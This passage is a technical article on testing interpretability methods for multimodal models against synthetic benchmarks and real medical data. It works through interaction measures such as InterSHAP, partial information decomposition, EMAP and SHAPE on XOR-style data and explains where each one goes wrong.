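# Validating interpretability methods for multimodal AI on synthetic benchmarks and real data

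## Multimodal models, interpretability methods and known answers

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that combines two or more types of input (modalities), such as an image and a text, to produce one output. An interpretability method is a procedure for finding what such an output depends on. The term also covers models designed to let a person see this directly.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes an invented but realistic case in which a model predicts pneumonia from a patient's chest X-ray and clinical note. The usual explanation has two parts: a heat map over the X-ray, bright where the lung looks cloudy, and highlighted words in the note, such as "cough". A clinician would find both sensible. The model may have combined the two sources, or it may have ignored the X-ray and responded to the word "cough" alone, because notes with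 that word often came with a pneumonia label in the training data. The heat map and highlighted words could look the same in both cases.

Checking an explanation of the model's output requires a case where someone already knows what the output depends on. A clinician's approval is not enough, because the clinician knows medicine but not how the model works internally. Accuracy is not enough either, because a model that uses only the note may be right most of the time. Researchers could blank out the X-ray and see whether the prediction changes, but a model trained on real X-rays has never processed a blank one, and its response may have little to do with how it uses real ones. Nobody knows what the output depends on in hospital data, so researchers construct cases where they do know. Most of the difficulty is in stating exactly what they know about those cases.

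### What the methods report

Most methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. A part may be an image patch, a word, a stretch of a time series or a whole modality. In the simplest version, a part's score is the model's output on the full input minus its output after that part is altered or removed. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) present this as a general recipe in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Other attributions come from attention weights, which many networks use to control how much each element of the input feeds into the processing of another. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies of attention-based models from January 2020 to early 2024 and found that attention was the most common basis for explanations and that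 most evaluation of those explanations was unsystematic. Agarwal objects that attention shows where a network routes its signals rather than what decides its output, since masking a strongly attended image region may leave the prediction unchanged.

Some scores instead measure cross-modal interaction, which *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) defines as a change in the model's response that no single modality accounts for and that arises only when both are present. In sarcasm, for example, friendly words and a mocking tone together convey something that adding up their separate meanings would not give.

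Other methods look inside the model for internal features or latent variables. A latent variable is a hidden quantity, such as the severity of a disease, that underlies several observed inputs. A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool, is a second network that re-encodes the model's activity so that only a few units respond to any given input and, ideally, each unit represents one recognisable thing. Agarwal doubts that these tools carry over easily to multimodal models, because separate autoencoders for each modality obscure what the modalities share and a joint one quickly becomes too large to train.

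The known answer needed for a test depends on what the method produces. For an attribution, it is a list of input parts with their weights; for an interaction score, the amount of interaction; and for a latent variable, the variable's value in each sample.

### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

How much interaction a task requires depends on how the data distribute information across the modalities. Suppose that each modality and the label are single binary digits. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. In each of the three tables below, the two modalities together determine the label, so the total information they provide about it is one bit.

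In a case of pure redundancy, both modalities hold the same digit and the label copies it. Either modality is enough.

| Modality 1 | Modality 2 | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

In a case of pure uniqueness, the label equals modality 1, and modality 2 is an unrelated coin toss.

| Modality 1 | Modality 2 | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
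| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

In a case of pure synergy, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two digits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The two modalities together determine the label, but neither alone helps predict it.

| Modality 1 | Modality 2 | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
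| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The copy and XOR tables are the textbook examples of Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, and the single-input table appears in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019). (In that paper "COPY gate" means a label that records both inputs side by side, which is not the copy shown here.)

The general scheme, partial information decomposition, comes from *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), and Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, brought it into multimodal learning. It splits the information that two modalities X1 and X2 carry about a label Y into redundancy R, uniqueness U1 and U2, and synergy S:

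I(X1, X2; Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

I(X1; Y) = R + U1

I(X2; Y) = R + U2

Ordinary information theory gives the left-hand sides, but the three equations have four unknowns, so solving them requires another definition. Subtracting the two lower equations from the top one gives only S − R, which an older measure used as synergy. Griffith and Koch show the problem with this using a label made of one copied digit and one XOR digit. The label has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, so the difference is zero.

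Liang and colleagues fill the gap with a definition that compares the true joint distribution of modalities and label with a set of alternatives. The set contains every distribution in which each modality alone relates to the label exactly as before, while the pairing of the two modalities may change. Synergy is the total information about the label in the true distribution minus the total in the alternative that has the least. For XOR, each modality alone has no relation to the label, so the set includes a distribution in which all three are independent coin tosses. That distribution carries zero bits about the label, so the whole bit in the true distribution is synergy.

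These three tables are uncontroversial, but mixed cases are less so. For the logical AND of two independent digits, the definition gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, whereas Griffith and Koch, starting from two earlier measures, could at first only place the synergy between 0.189 and 0.5 bits. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that, with three or more sources, no decomposition can satisfy three natural demands at once: that no component is negative, that relabelling the values changes nothing, and that a label which merely copies its sources gets the redundancy one would expect. A claim such as "the true synergy is 0.5 bits" therefore depends on the definition used, even when the experimenter wrote every rule behind the data.

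### The Shapley interaction index, worked by hand

Redundancy and synergy, measured in bits, describe a dataset. Finding out what a trained model does with its modalities requires examining its outputs, and one widely used tool for this is the Shapley interaction index. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players according to how much each adds by joining. Here the players are the modalities, and the payoff is f, the probability the model assigns to the class it predicts from the full input.

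With two modalities, one sample needs four outputs: f(none), f(1), f(2) and f(both), where the brackets name the modalities on show. Wenderoth and colleagues hide a modality by swapping in the same modality from other samples and averaging the results. The output then splits into three parts:

own part of modality 1 = f(1) − f(none)

own part of modality 2 = f(2) − f(none)

interaction = f(both) − f(1) − f(2) + f(none)

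They add up to f(both) − f(none), the input's total effect on the prediction. If the model just adds the contributions of its modalities, the interaction is zero.

A model that has learned XOR perfectly gives the class a probability of 0.5 when it is shown neither modality. The probability is still 0.5 when it is shown only one, so f(1) = f(2) = 0.5. When it is shown both, it is certain, so f(both) = 1. Each modality's own part is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

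The plain Shapley value would not have shown this. It averages what a modality adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For XOR, these are 0 and 0.5, so each modality gets 0.25. Each modality also gets 0.25 in a purely additive model with outputs 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. Attributions at the level of modalities are therefore the same for both models, while the interaction index differs.

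Wenderoth and colleagues propose InterSHAP, a score that turns the index into a percentage. It divides the absolute value of the interaction by the sum of the absolute values of all three parts. Their notation splits the interaction into two equal halves, one for each order of the pair, which add up to the whole. For the XOR model this gives 0.5/0.5 = 100%, and when they ran the XOR rule itself as the model, the score was 99.7%.

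*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) provides four numbers for a less extreme case. Its models predict the survival of brain-tumour patients from microscope slides and gene expression. The outputs are 0 with neither input, 0.4 with the slide alone, 0.6 with gene expression alone and 1.05 with both. These are log-risk scores, the raw output of a survival model, so they can exceed 1. The slide's own contribution is 0.4 and that of gene expression is 0.6, so the interaction is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05 and its share is 0.05/1.05, about 4.8%. The paper reports 2.4% for the same numbers because its calculation includes half of the interaction in the slide's own contribution.

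The table adds two models for the copy data from the previous section. One predicts with certainty from either modality alone, and the other uses only modality 1.

| Model | f(none) | f(1) | f(2) | f(both) | Own parts | Interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Log-risk example | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
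| Copy, either suffices | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |
| Copy, reads modality 1 only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 | 0% |

The copy data in the fourth row contain no synergy, yet the model gets an interaction share of 33%. Its interaction is negative because the second modality adds nothing once the model has the first, and the ratio drops the sign. A high InterSHAP score therefore means that the model departs from simple addition, not necessarily that it found something in the combination that neither modality held.

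Such a percentage depends on several choices besides the model, including the scale of the output. Suppose the log-risk scores were 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which are exactly additive, so the interaction is zero. Exponentiating them gives risks of 1, 1.49, 1.82 and 2.72, and the same model now has an interaction share of about 24%. Swift and colleagues work on the log scale for this reason.

The result also depends on how a modality is hidden. For one of their models, the share was 3.03% when they replaced the hidden modality with its average over the dataset and 12.13% when they replaced it with zeros, an input far from anything in the training data. The method of averaging over samples matters as well. To score a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average the signed interactions first, so +0.3 in half of the patients and −0.3 in the other half average to zero. Swift and colleagues take the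 absolute value for each patient, which would give 0.3. Both procedures are called InterSHAP, but their percentages are not comparable.

With more than two modalities, the index averages the same four-term difference over every subset of the other modalities. The number of outputs per sample doubles with each added modality, and the score still measures only pairwise interactions.

### Data ground truth and model ground truth

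The two copy models in the table use the same data and have the same perfect accuracy, but the correct answers for them are 33% and 0%. Knowing how the data were generated is therefore not enough to determine the correct answer for either model.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ground truth. Data ground truth is the set of features that determine the label in the process that generated the data. Model ground truth is the set of features that influence the trained model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the intended rule. An experimenter who writes the generating program already knows the data ground truth. Finding the model ground truth takes more work, because training rewards only correct outputs, and a model can usually produce them in more than one way.

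In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both counted towards the label. They trained a network that reached 100% accuracy on the training set using only the objects at the edge. Scoring attribution methods against the design of these images would therefore penalise a method that correctly highlights only the edge objects, while giving full marks to one that highlights every object, including those the network doesn't use.

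Whether an evaluation should use the model ground truth or the data ground truth depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether the pneumonia model uses X-rays needs the model ground truth, including any shortcuts. A biologist who trains a model to learn which genes drive a disease needs the data ground truth, because a faithful account of a model that relies on a shortcut is of little use for finding those genes. For this purpose, both the model and the method have to be right, and a test that finds an error does not by itself show which of them is wrong.

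### Faithfulness and plausibility

The clinician in the opening case might confuse two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. These standard terms come from language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. The heat map over the cloudy lung is plausible whether or not the model used the X-ray, but it is faithful only if the model did use it.

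Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. They argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Labels that people provide record what the model should have used rather than what it did use. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though every highlight was arbitrary. They hold "inherently interpretable" models to the same standard, because that description is also a claim that needs to be tested.

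An attribution can look plausible and still be wrong. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) took 307 people with complete records and hid costly modalities, such as amyloid brain scans and spinal fluid markers. Kamalov then filled the gaps in five ways and computed Shapley values for each modality. Modalities that the model had never received still got 12% to 23% of the total attribution. Readers could easily miss this error, because they would expect an amyloid scan to contribute to a dementia forecast.

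Kamalov counts this "phantom attribution" as unfaithful. However, the filled-in value did enter the model and may well have changed its output, so the score can be correct as a description of the model's arithmetic even though it is wrong about the patient's evidence. Whether the attribution is unfaithful depends on which of the two it is meant to describe.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think this is generally the case. They see faithfulness as a shared but incomplete requirement that each measure completes differently. Sufficiency, for example, measures whether the prediction survives when only the highlighted part is kept, and comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when that part is removed. The copy model is certain from either modality, so its probability stays at 1 in both tests. The explanation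 "it used modality 1" therefore gets a perfect result for sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that tests whether attributions predict the size of output changes, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an evaluator must justify the choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. This choice matters particularly when modalities are redundant, as is common in medicine.

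### From synthetic to natural data

How much is known in advance depends on where the data come from. Synthetic data come entirely from a program with known rules, as in the truth tables above or computer-drawn pictures of birds whose wings an experimenter can remove without leaving a hole. Agarwal calls for multimodal tasks of this kind in which the contribution of each modality is known. Even synthetic data may allow more than one valid explanation, according to the catalogue of evaluation methods at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Semi-synthetic data are natural data to which the experimenter adds a known feature or effect, such as a small trigger pattern that changes a photograph's label, and only the added part is known. Natural data, such as hospital scans and notes, are realistic but have no known answers. Wenderoth and colleagues call this a significant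 limitation of their own tests on medical data, where the true amount of synergy or redundancy is unknown. Expert annotations can be used instead, but DFKI classifies them under plausibility. Removing part of a natural input means replacing it with something else, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that the result may be unlike any input the model has seen.

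## Tests on synthetic data whose informative features are known

A researcher who wrote the program that generated a dataset can measure a method's error by comparing the score it gives with the correct score. The researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as the amount of synergy, which isn't possible with hospital records. These tests require few resources, so they can also be used to screen methods. A method that cannot find an interaction in a task that contains nothing else has little chance of finding one among thousands of correlated clinical variables. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because synthetic tasks this simple leave out most of what makes real data difficult.

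### InterSHAP on XOR data

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on HD-XOR (high-dimensional XOR) data. For each sample, the generator independently draws two digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and sets the label to their XOR. It then turns each digit into a long vector of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −0.35 for a 0 or +0.35 for a 1. The digit can be identified from the whole vector but not from any single number. Finally, a random matrix mixes the numbers into a modality of about 100 features. Each dataset has 20,000 samples, and the four settings differ in which modalities encode each digit.

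| Setting | Modality 1 | Modality 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | first digit | second digit | XOR of the digits |
| Uniqueness | both digits | noise | XOR of the digits |
| Redundancy | both digits | both digits | XOR of the digits |
| Random | noise | noise | coin toss |

The uniqueness setting is a good negative control for measures of cross-modal interaction. A model still has to combine two digits, but both are in the same modality, so their scores should be zero.

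To rule out errors by a trained network, Wenderoth and colleagues first used the XOR rule itself as the model. InterSHAP was 0.0% for uniqueness and 99.7% for synergy; the correct values are 0% and 100%. They then trained small three-layer networks that receive both modalities joined at the input (early fusion), and the scores were 0.2% and 98.0%.

The network's InterSHAP score was 38.6% on redundant data and 57.8% on random data. There is no agreed correct score for either dataset. For redundant data, the correct score depends on which modalities the network uses, as it did for the two copy models. Random data contain nothing to learn, and the network's predictions were no better than chance. Yet it assigned its chosen class an average probability of about 0.80, so it was responding to something in the noise. Wenderoth and colleagues interpret the 57.8% as evidence that InterSHAP does not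 depend on a model's accuracy. The formula does not depend on accuracy, but almost any score above zero would have supported the same conclusion.

In their breakdown of the redundant case, the probability of the predicted class rises from 0.5 with neither modality to about 0.98 with both. Modality 1 contributes 0.27 of the rise, modality 2 contributes 0.03 and the interaction 0.19. Modality 1 alone therefore raises the probability only to about 0.77, although it contains both digits. This may be because the method hides modality 2 by replacing it with one from another sample. The replacement's digits often contradict those in modality 1, which never happens in the redundant training data. Part of the 38.6% may therefore come from these unusual test inputs.

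Scores for single samples are less stable. Even for the exact rule, per-sample scores averaged 1.8% for uniqueness and 96.9% for synergy. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to errors from the random swaps, which cancel out over a whole dataset. For the trained network, the synergy score was 85.8% with a standard deviation of 12.1 points, and the redundancy score was 37.3% with a standard deviation of 25.0. This instability matters in medicine, where explanations for individual patients are one of the method's advertised benefits.

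### Three and four modalities

In the synergy setting, the network's InterSHAP score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they define XOR for more than two modalities as "exactly one digit is 1", so the label must be 0 whenever two modalities hold a 1, and the task no longer requires all of them. Second, the networks may have learned the task less well, since their F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives each class equal weight, fell from 94.4 to 79.2 and then 76.4. They add that they cannot rule out InterSHAP itself as a cause.

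Running the exact rule with three and four modalities would have helped to separate these causes, but the paper doesn't report those scores. They can be calculated by hand by averaging the formula over all combinations of digits, which are equally likely. The table compares the results with those of the trained networks. It also includes parity, another way to extend XOR, in which the label is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

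| Model | 2 modalities | 3 modalities | 4 modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly-one rule, calculated | 100% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Parity rule, calculated | 100% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Trained networks, as reported | 98.0% | 88.8% | 64.1% |

A perfect model of the exactly-one rule would score 87.5% with four modalities, so the rule accounts for roughly a third of the fall. Most of the rest probably reflects what the networks failed to learn.

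The parity row supports the suspicion about InterSHAP. Parity is fully synergistic, since no set of modalities helps until the last one is present, so the natural score would be 100%. With three modalities, the output stays at 0.5 until all three are visible and then becomes 1. The interaction of any pair is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0 when the third modality is hidden and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 when it is visible, which averages to 0.25. The three pairs add up to 0.75, but the total effect is only 0.5, so the modalities' individual contributions must add up to −0.25. InterSHAP drops the minus sign, giving a score of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 75%. A low score with many modalities can therefore come from the arithmetic of a pairwise index, even when the data, model and code are perfect.

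### PID, EMAP and SHAPE on the same data

Wenderoth and colleagues ran three older measures on HD-XOR for comparison, including the synergy term of the partial information decomposition (PID). Liang and colleagues built two estimators for this term. CVX sorts the inputs into a limited number of bins or clusters and computes the term exactly for those. BATCH trains neural networks to approximate it for continuous data. Both estimators describe a dataset when applied to its true labels and a model when applied to its predictions.

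Both estimators, CVX and BATCH, gave the exact values for AND, OR and XOR of single binary digits. Liang and colleagues then hid 50-dimensional vectors in high-dimensional inputs, which is closer to real data. When the data contained only synergy, its true value was about 0.56 bits, but CVX estimated 0.14 and BATCH 0.15, about a quarter of that. Both correctly found synergy to be the largest component, but they also found some redundancy, although the data were generated without any. The 0.56 is itself approximate, because Liang and colleagues derived the total information from the accuracy of the best model.

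The second measure, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), comes from Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* It measures how accurate a model remains without its interactions. The researcher runs the model on every text in the test set paired with every image, including mismatched pairs. The additive prediction for one pair is then

average output for this text + average output for this image − average output overall

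Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive prediction comes closer to the model's outputs in squared error. For an XOR model that outputs +1 when the digits differ and −1 when they match, all three averages are 0. The additive prediction is therefore always 0, and accuracy falls to chance.

In a synthetic test of EMAP, each modality encodes a random vector, and the label depends on whether the vectors' dot product is positive. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% under EMAP. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images balanced so that answering requires both the question and the image, a large pretrained model's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. Performance hardly changed on six of seven ordinary image-and-text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of tweets. Several of the models had beaten a linear model on those tasks, and researchers would usually have credited this to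 the models' ability to learn interactions.

EMAP fails to detect some synergy. The AND of two digits has 0.5 bits of synergy under the definition Liang and colleagues use. For a model that outputs 1 when both digits are 1 and 0 otherwise, the additive prediction is 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the others. A cut-off at 0.5 classifies every case correctly, so EMAP shows no loss of accuracy.

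The third measure is SHAPE, from Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*. For two modalities its cooperation score has the same four terms as the Shapley interaction index, but with the model's accuracy V in place of its output:

cooperation = V(both) − V(1) − V(2) + V(none)

When one modality is missing, Hu and colleagues replace it with zeros. For V(none), they use the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. They tested SHAPE only on natural datasets. Cooperation was between 0 and 1 point for tweets with images, where text alone is enough. It was above 42 points for three of the four models that compared two sentences, a task that needs both. These results match expectations, but nobody knew the correct cooperation values for these datasets.

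The HD-XOR results for all four measures follow. The EMAP row gives the loss, which is in F1 points, as is SHAPE, and "rule" means the XOR rule used as the model.

| Measure | Uniqueness, rule | Uniqueness, network | Synergy, rule | Synergy, network | Redundancy, network | Random, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| PID synergy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
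| EMAP | 0 | 0 | 49.1 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAPE | 1.6 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

All four measures separate uniqueness from synergy, so none fails the filter outright. Their magnitudes are harder to interpret. A noiseless XOR has one bit of synergy, but the PID estimate is 0.39, and the estimate is even higher for the network trained on noise. EMAP is close to zero for that network because its accuracy is already at chance and has no room to fall.

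SHAPE's odd values come partly from how the score is calculated. Wenderoth and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy, and always predicting the same one of two equally common classes gives an F1 of about 33. For the XOR rule, the formula then yields 100 − 50 − 50 + 33 = 33, almost exactly the reported 33.1. With redundant data, the score is negative for the same reason as the copy model's Shapley interaction. The 16.5 for a network that needs only one modality is a real error, which Wenderoth and colleagues attribute to SHAPE's masking and baseline values.

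### What a low score on medical data can mean

Wenderoth and colleagues then applied InterSHAP to two medical datasets. The first has gene activity (RNA) and protein levels for 7,132 blood-forming cells, and the task is to identify the cell type. InterSHAP was 1.9% for a network that combined the modalities early, 1.5% for one that combined them in the middle, and 0.4% for one that combined them just before the output. The second, MIMIC-III, has 36,212 intensive-care records with a few fixed facts about each patient and 24 hours of measurements. For predicting a group of diagnoses, InterSHAP was 1.2% for a simple model and 6.8% for a more elaborate one. For predicting when patients would die, it was 11.0% and 12.3%, respectively.

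The researchers acknowledge that the true level of synergy in these data is unknown, so they compared InterSHAP with the other measures instead. On the cell data, PID and SHAPE fell from early to late fusion, as InterSHAP did, while EMAP was zero throughout. This agreement is reassuring about the code, but the measures could agree and all be wrong.

The most obvious explanation for a low score is that the data contain little synergy, which can happen even when the generator was designed to produce it. Wenderoth and colleagues also used a second generator, in which the label depends on whether a sum of numbers from both modalities exceeds a threshold. In the setting meant to be fully synergistic, InterSHAP was only 15.1%. One modality alone gave an F1 of about 79, compared with 87.6 for both, so the low score was probably right despite the setting's name. For MIMIC, Liang and colleagues used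 the BATCH estimator and estimated 0.01 bits of synergy and 0.17 bits of information unique to one modality. This is consistent with a low InterSHAP score, although BATCH had found only a quarter of the synergy in their own synthetic test.

The model may instead have missed synergy that was in the data. On the fully synergistic HD-XOR data, a network with late fusion had an InterSHAP score of 0.5%, about the same as a network that needs no interaction. The score was correct, because the network's F1 of 49.7 was at chance and it had not learned the task. The MIMIC-III models may also have missed synergy, since those that combined both modalities did worse than a model with only one. For diagnosis, the single-modality model had an F1 of 80.7, while the two combined models had 56.8 and 58.0. For mortality, the figures were 17.8 against 15.5 and 15.7. These models are therefore poor evidence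 of what combining the modalities could offer.

Hessel and Lee suggest two reasons why a model might miss an interaction. Learning interactions may take far more data than learning separate contributions. Or the parts of the model that process each modality may be too weak to extract the features that would interact.

A method can also miss an interaction that the model uses, for instance by averaging over a dataset. In the cell data, the early-fusion network's overall score was 1.9%, but for the cells it classified as precursors of B cells, the interaction contributed 0.45 of a total rise in probability of about 0.52. Only 97 of the 7,132 cells are of this type, so they hardly affect the average. For the other rare type, precursors of monocytes, RNA contributed 0.60 and the interaction 0.12. Wenderoth and colleagues describe the predictions for both rare types as largely dependent on interactions,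 but their breakdown supports this only for the B-cell precursors.

Comparing the model's accuracy with that of each modality alone helps with the second possibility, and a breakdown by class helps with the third. Neither is enough to show that the data have no synergy.

### Redundancy and synergy in single samples

Yang, Wang and Hu (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level*, estimate redundancy, uniqueness and synergy for each sample. Their estimator, LSMI, uses pointwise information, which measures how much an observed input raises or lowers the log-probability of the actual label. It is negative if the input points to the wrong label. The decomposition again needs one definition of its own, and Yang and colleagues supply a formula for redundancy:

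r = min(h(x1), h(x2)) − min(h(x1|y), h(x2|y))

Here h(x) is the surprise of seeing the value x, defined as the negative logarithm of its probability, and h(x|y) is the surprise when the label y is already known. Neural networks estimate both from the data.

The first tests of LSMI used logic circuits with a little noise added to the inputs. For XOR, where the true synergy is one bit, or 0.693 nats, LSMI gave 0.691 nats. For OR, it gave 0.215 nats of redundancy and 0.345 of synergy, and the true values are 0.215 and 0.347. In a third dataset, the output was XOR for half of the samples and the reverse of modality 2 for the other half, so uniqueness and synergy should each be 0.347 nats. LSMI gave 0.336 and 0.347. CVX was almost as accurate on all three datasets, so these tests hardly distinguish the two methods.

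A test with mixtures of Gaussian distributions separates LSMI, CVX and BATCH better. Yang and colleagues changed the correlation between the modalities within each class in seven steps from −1 to 1 and kept each modality's own relation to the label fixed, so only synergy should change. LSMI stayed close to the calculated values, while CVX and BATCH followed the trend but drifted away from those values.

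The redundancy formula has a weakness that these results do not reveal. In the earlier table of pure uniqueness, the label copies modality 1. Before the label is known, each digit has a surprise of one bit, so the first minimum is 1. Given the label, modality 1 has no surprise, so the second minimum is 0. The formula therefore gives one bit of redundancy, and the other equations then give modality 2 a uniqueness of −1 bit and add one bit of synergy. With continuous inputs, the result depends on which modality has the lower surprise, and rescaling the features can change that, so good results on the noisy circuits do not guarantee good results on features with other scales.

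On natural data, Yang and colleagues measured what models learn from videos of actions with sound, such as playing the drums. They kept the data fixed and varied where the network combines sound and image. When it combined them at the input, estimated synergy was 1.445 nats and redundancy 1.238. When it combined them after four separate layers, synergy was 0.181 and redundancy 2.335, while the total stayed at about 3.42. Even if these estimates are imprecise, such a shift cannot come from the data, so a synergy estimate from one trained network is not a property of the dataset.

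### A fault that synthetic data exposed

The best argument for synthetic tests is a case where one led to a fix in the method being tested. *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) introduces InTense, a network meant to be readable without a separate explanation method. InTense multiplies the modalities' internal features together and learns a relevance score for each modality and each product. A high score for the product of modalities 1 and 2 should mean that their interaction matters.

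Their first generator produces ten modalities, each a random string of the letters A, C, G and T. It inserts a short sequence that marks the class, "TCG" for positive and "AGC" for negative, into three of them, and the probability of insertion differs between the three. InTense gave these three high relevance, in the order of their insertion probabilities, and gave the other seven very little.

The second generator has three modalities. The label is positive when a given sequence appears in exactly one of the first two (XOR), and the third is irrelevant. MultiRoute, an earlier interpretable model, and InTense before its repair both assigned most relevance to the product of all three modalities.

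Varshneya and colleagues traced the fault to constant features. If a network learns a feature that is always 1 in one modality, multiplying by it changes nothing, so a product of features from different modalities can represent the contribution of just one. The training penalty also encourages this. Two separate contributions with weights 3 and 4 add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty, but the same two inside one product add only √(3² + 4²) = 5.

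For two modalities, the remedy is to subtract each feature's average before multiplying, which turns any constant feature into zero. This is not enough for three modalities, because two features that vary can still have a constant product. For example, if two features are always both +1 or both −1, their product is always 1. The full correction therefore also subtracts the averages of such products. With this correction, InTense gave high relevance only to the product of modalities 1 and 2. On real data, researchers could have mistaken the faulty scores for evidence of a complex three-way interaction.

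They then applied InTense to six real datasets. It was more accurate than the other interpretable models on all six, except on one where their own variant of it did better. They could check the relevance scores only by seeing whether modalities that predict well alone also score highly. In the four datasets where they made this comparison, text was the most accurate modality alone and had the highest relevance score. In the humour dataset, however, text alone was 58.3% accurate, audio 57.2% and video 57.3%, while their relevance scores were 0.77, 0.15 and 0.07. Text was only about one percentage point more accurate than the others, but its relevance score was at least five times as high. This check also cannot validate the interaction scores, because modalities can interact even when neither predicts anything alone, as in XOR.

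### What the generators leave out

These studies reuse the same few rules. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer PID-based score on AND, XOR, copied and single-input digits, and on sums and products of two Gaussian variables. It then applied the score to large vision-language models and found that text contributed between 49% and 65%. The score divides each modality's unique information by the total unique information. That total is zero for XOR and copied digits, so the score is undefined for both, and the vision-language results depend on how much unique information those models have.

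A synthetic data generator contains only the interactions its designer thought of, usually in a form that suits the method being tested. The designer also chooses how to represent the inputs. Liang and colleagues took points from two Gaussian clusters and computed redundancy twice, first with the x and y coordinates as the two modalities and then with an angle and a distance. Redundancy was zero with the angle and distance, although the points and the total information were the same.

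Interactions in hospital data can take forms that none of these generators produce. For example, a note may record a drug at nine o'clock and the heart rate may change at eleven, and the meaning of that change depends on the drug, the dose and the delay. A word such as "left" in a radiology request matters only for one region of the image. A method could pass every test described here without being tested on either kind of interaction.

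## Tests on models whose reasoning is known

When an explanation disagrees with the design of the synthetic data, the explanation method may be wrong, or the network may not have learned to use the designed features. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this ambiguity the blame problem and finds it in most ways of evaluating explanations, including removing features and comparing explanations with human reasoning.

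*OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses data in well-separated clusters with independent features to try to avoid the problem. Any accurate model should then have to use the designed features. Akhavan Rahnama plotted a network trained on such data and still found a mismatch between the design and the network. The design treated the horizontal feature as irrelevant for one cluster, but the nearest decision boundary separated the points along that feature.

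The network that ignored the central objects in its images, described earlier, is an extreme case of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained it on only two images, one per class. They cut each image into a part with the central object and a part with the edge object. The network classified every edge part correctly and did no better than guessing on the central parts. A larger and more varied training set would make a network less likely to ignore the central objects, but 100% accuracy would not rule that out.

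Researchers have answered the objection in two ways. Some write the network's weights themselves, so that it can't learn an unintended strategy in training. Others train the network on data chosen so that they can check which strategy it learned.

### Networks with weights set by hand

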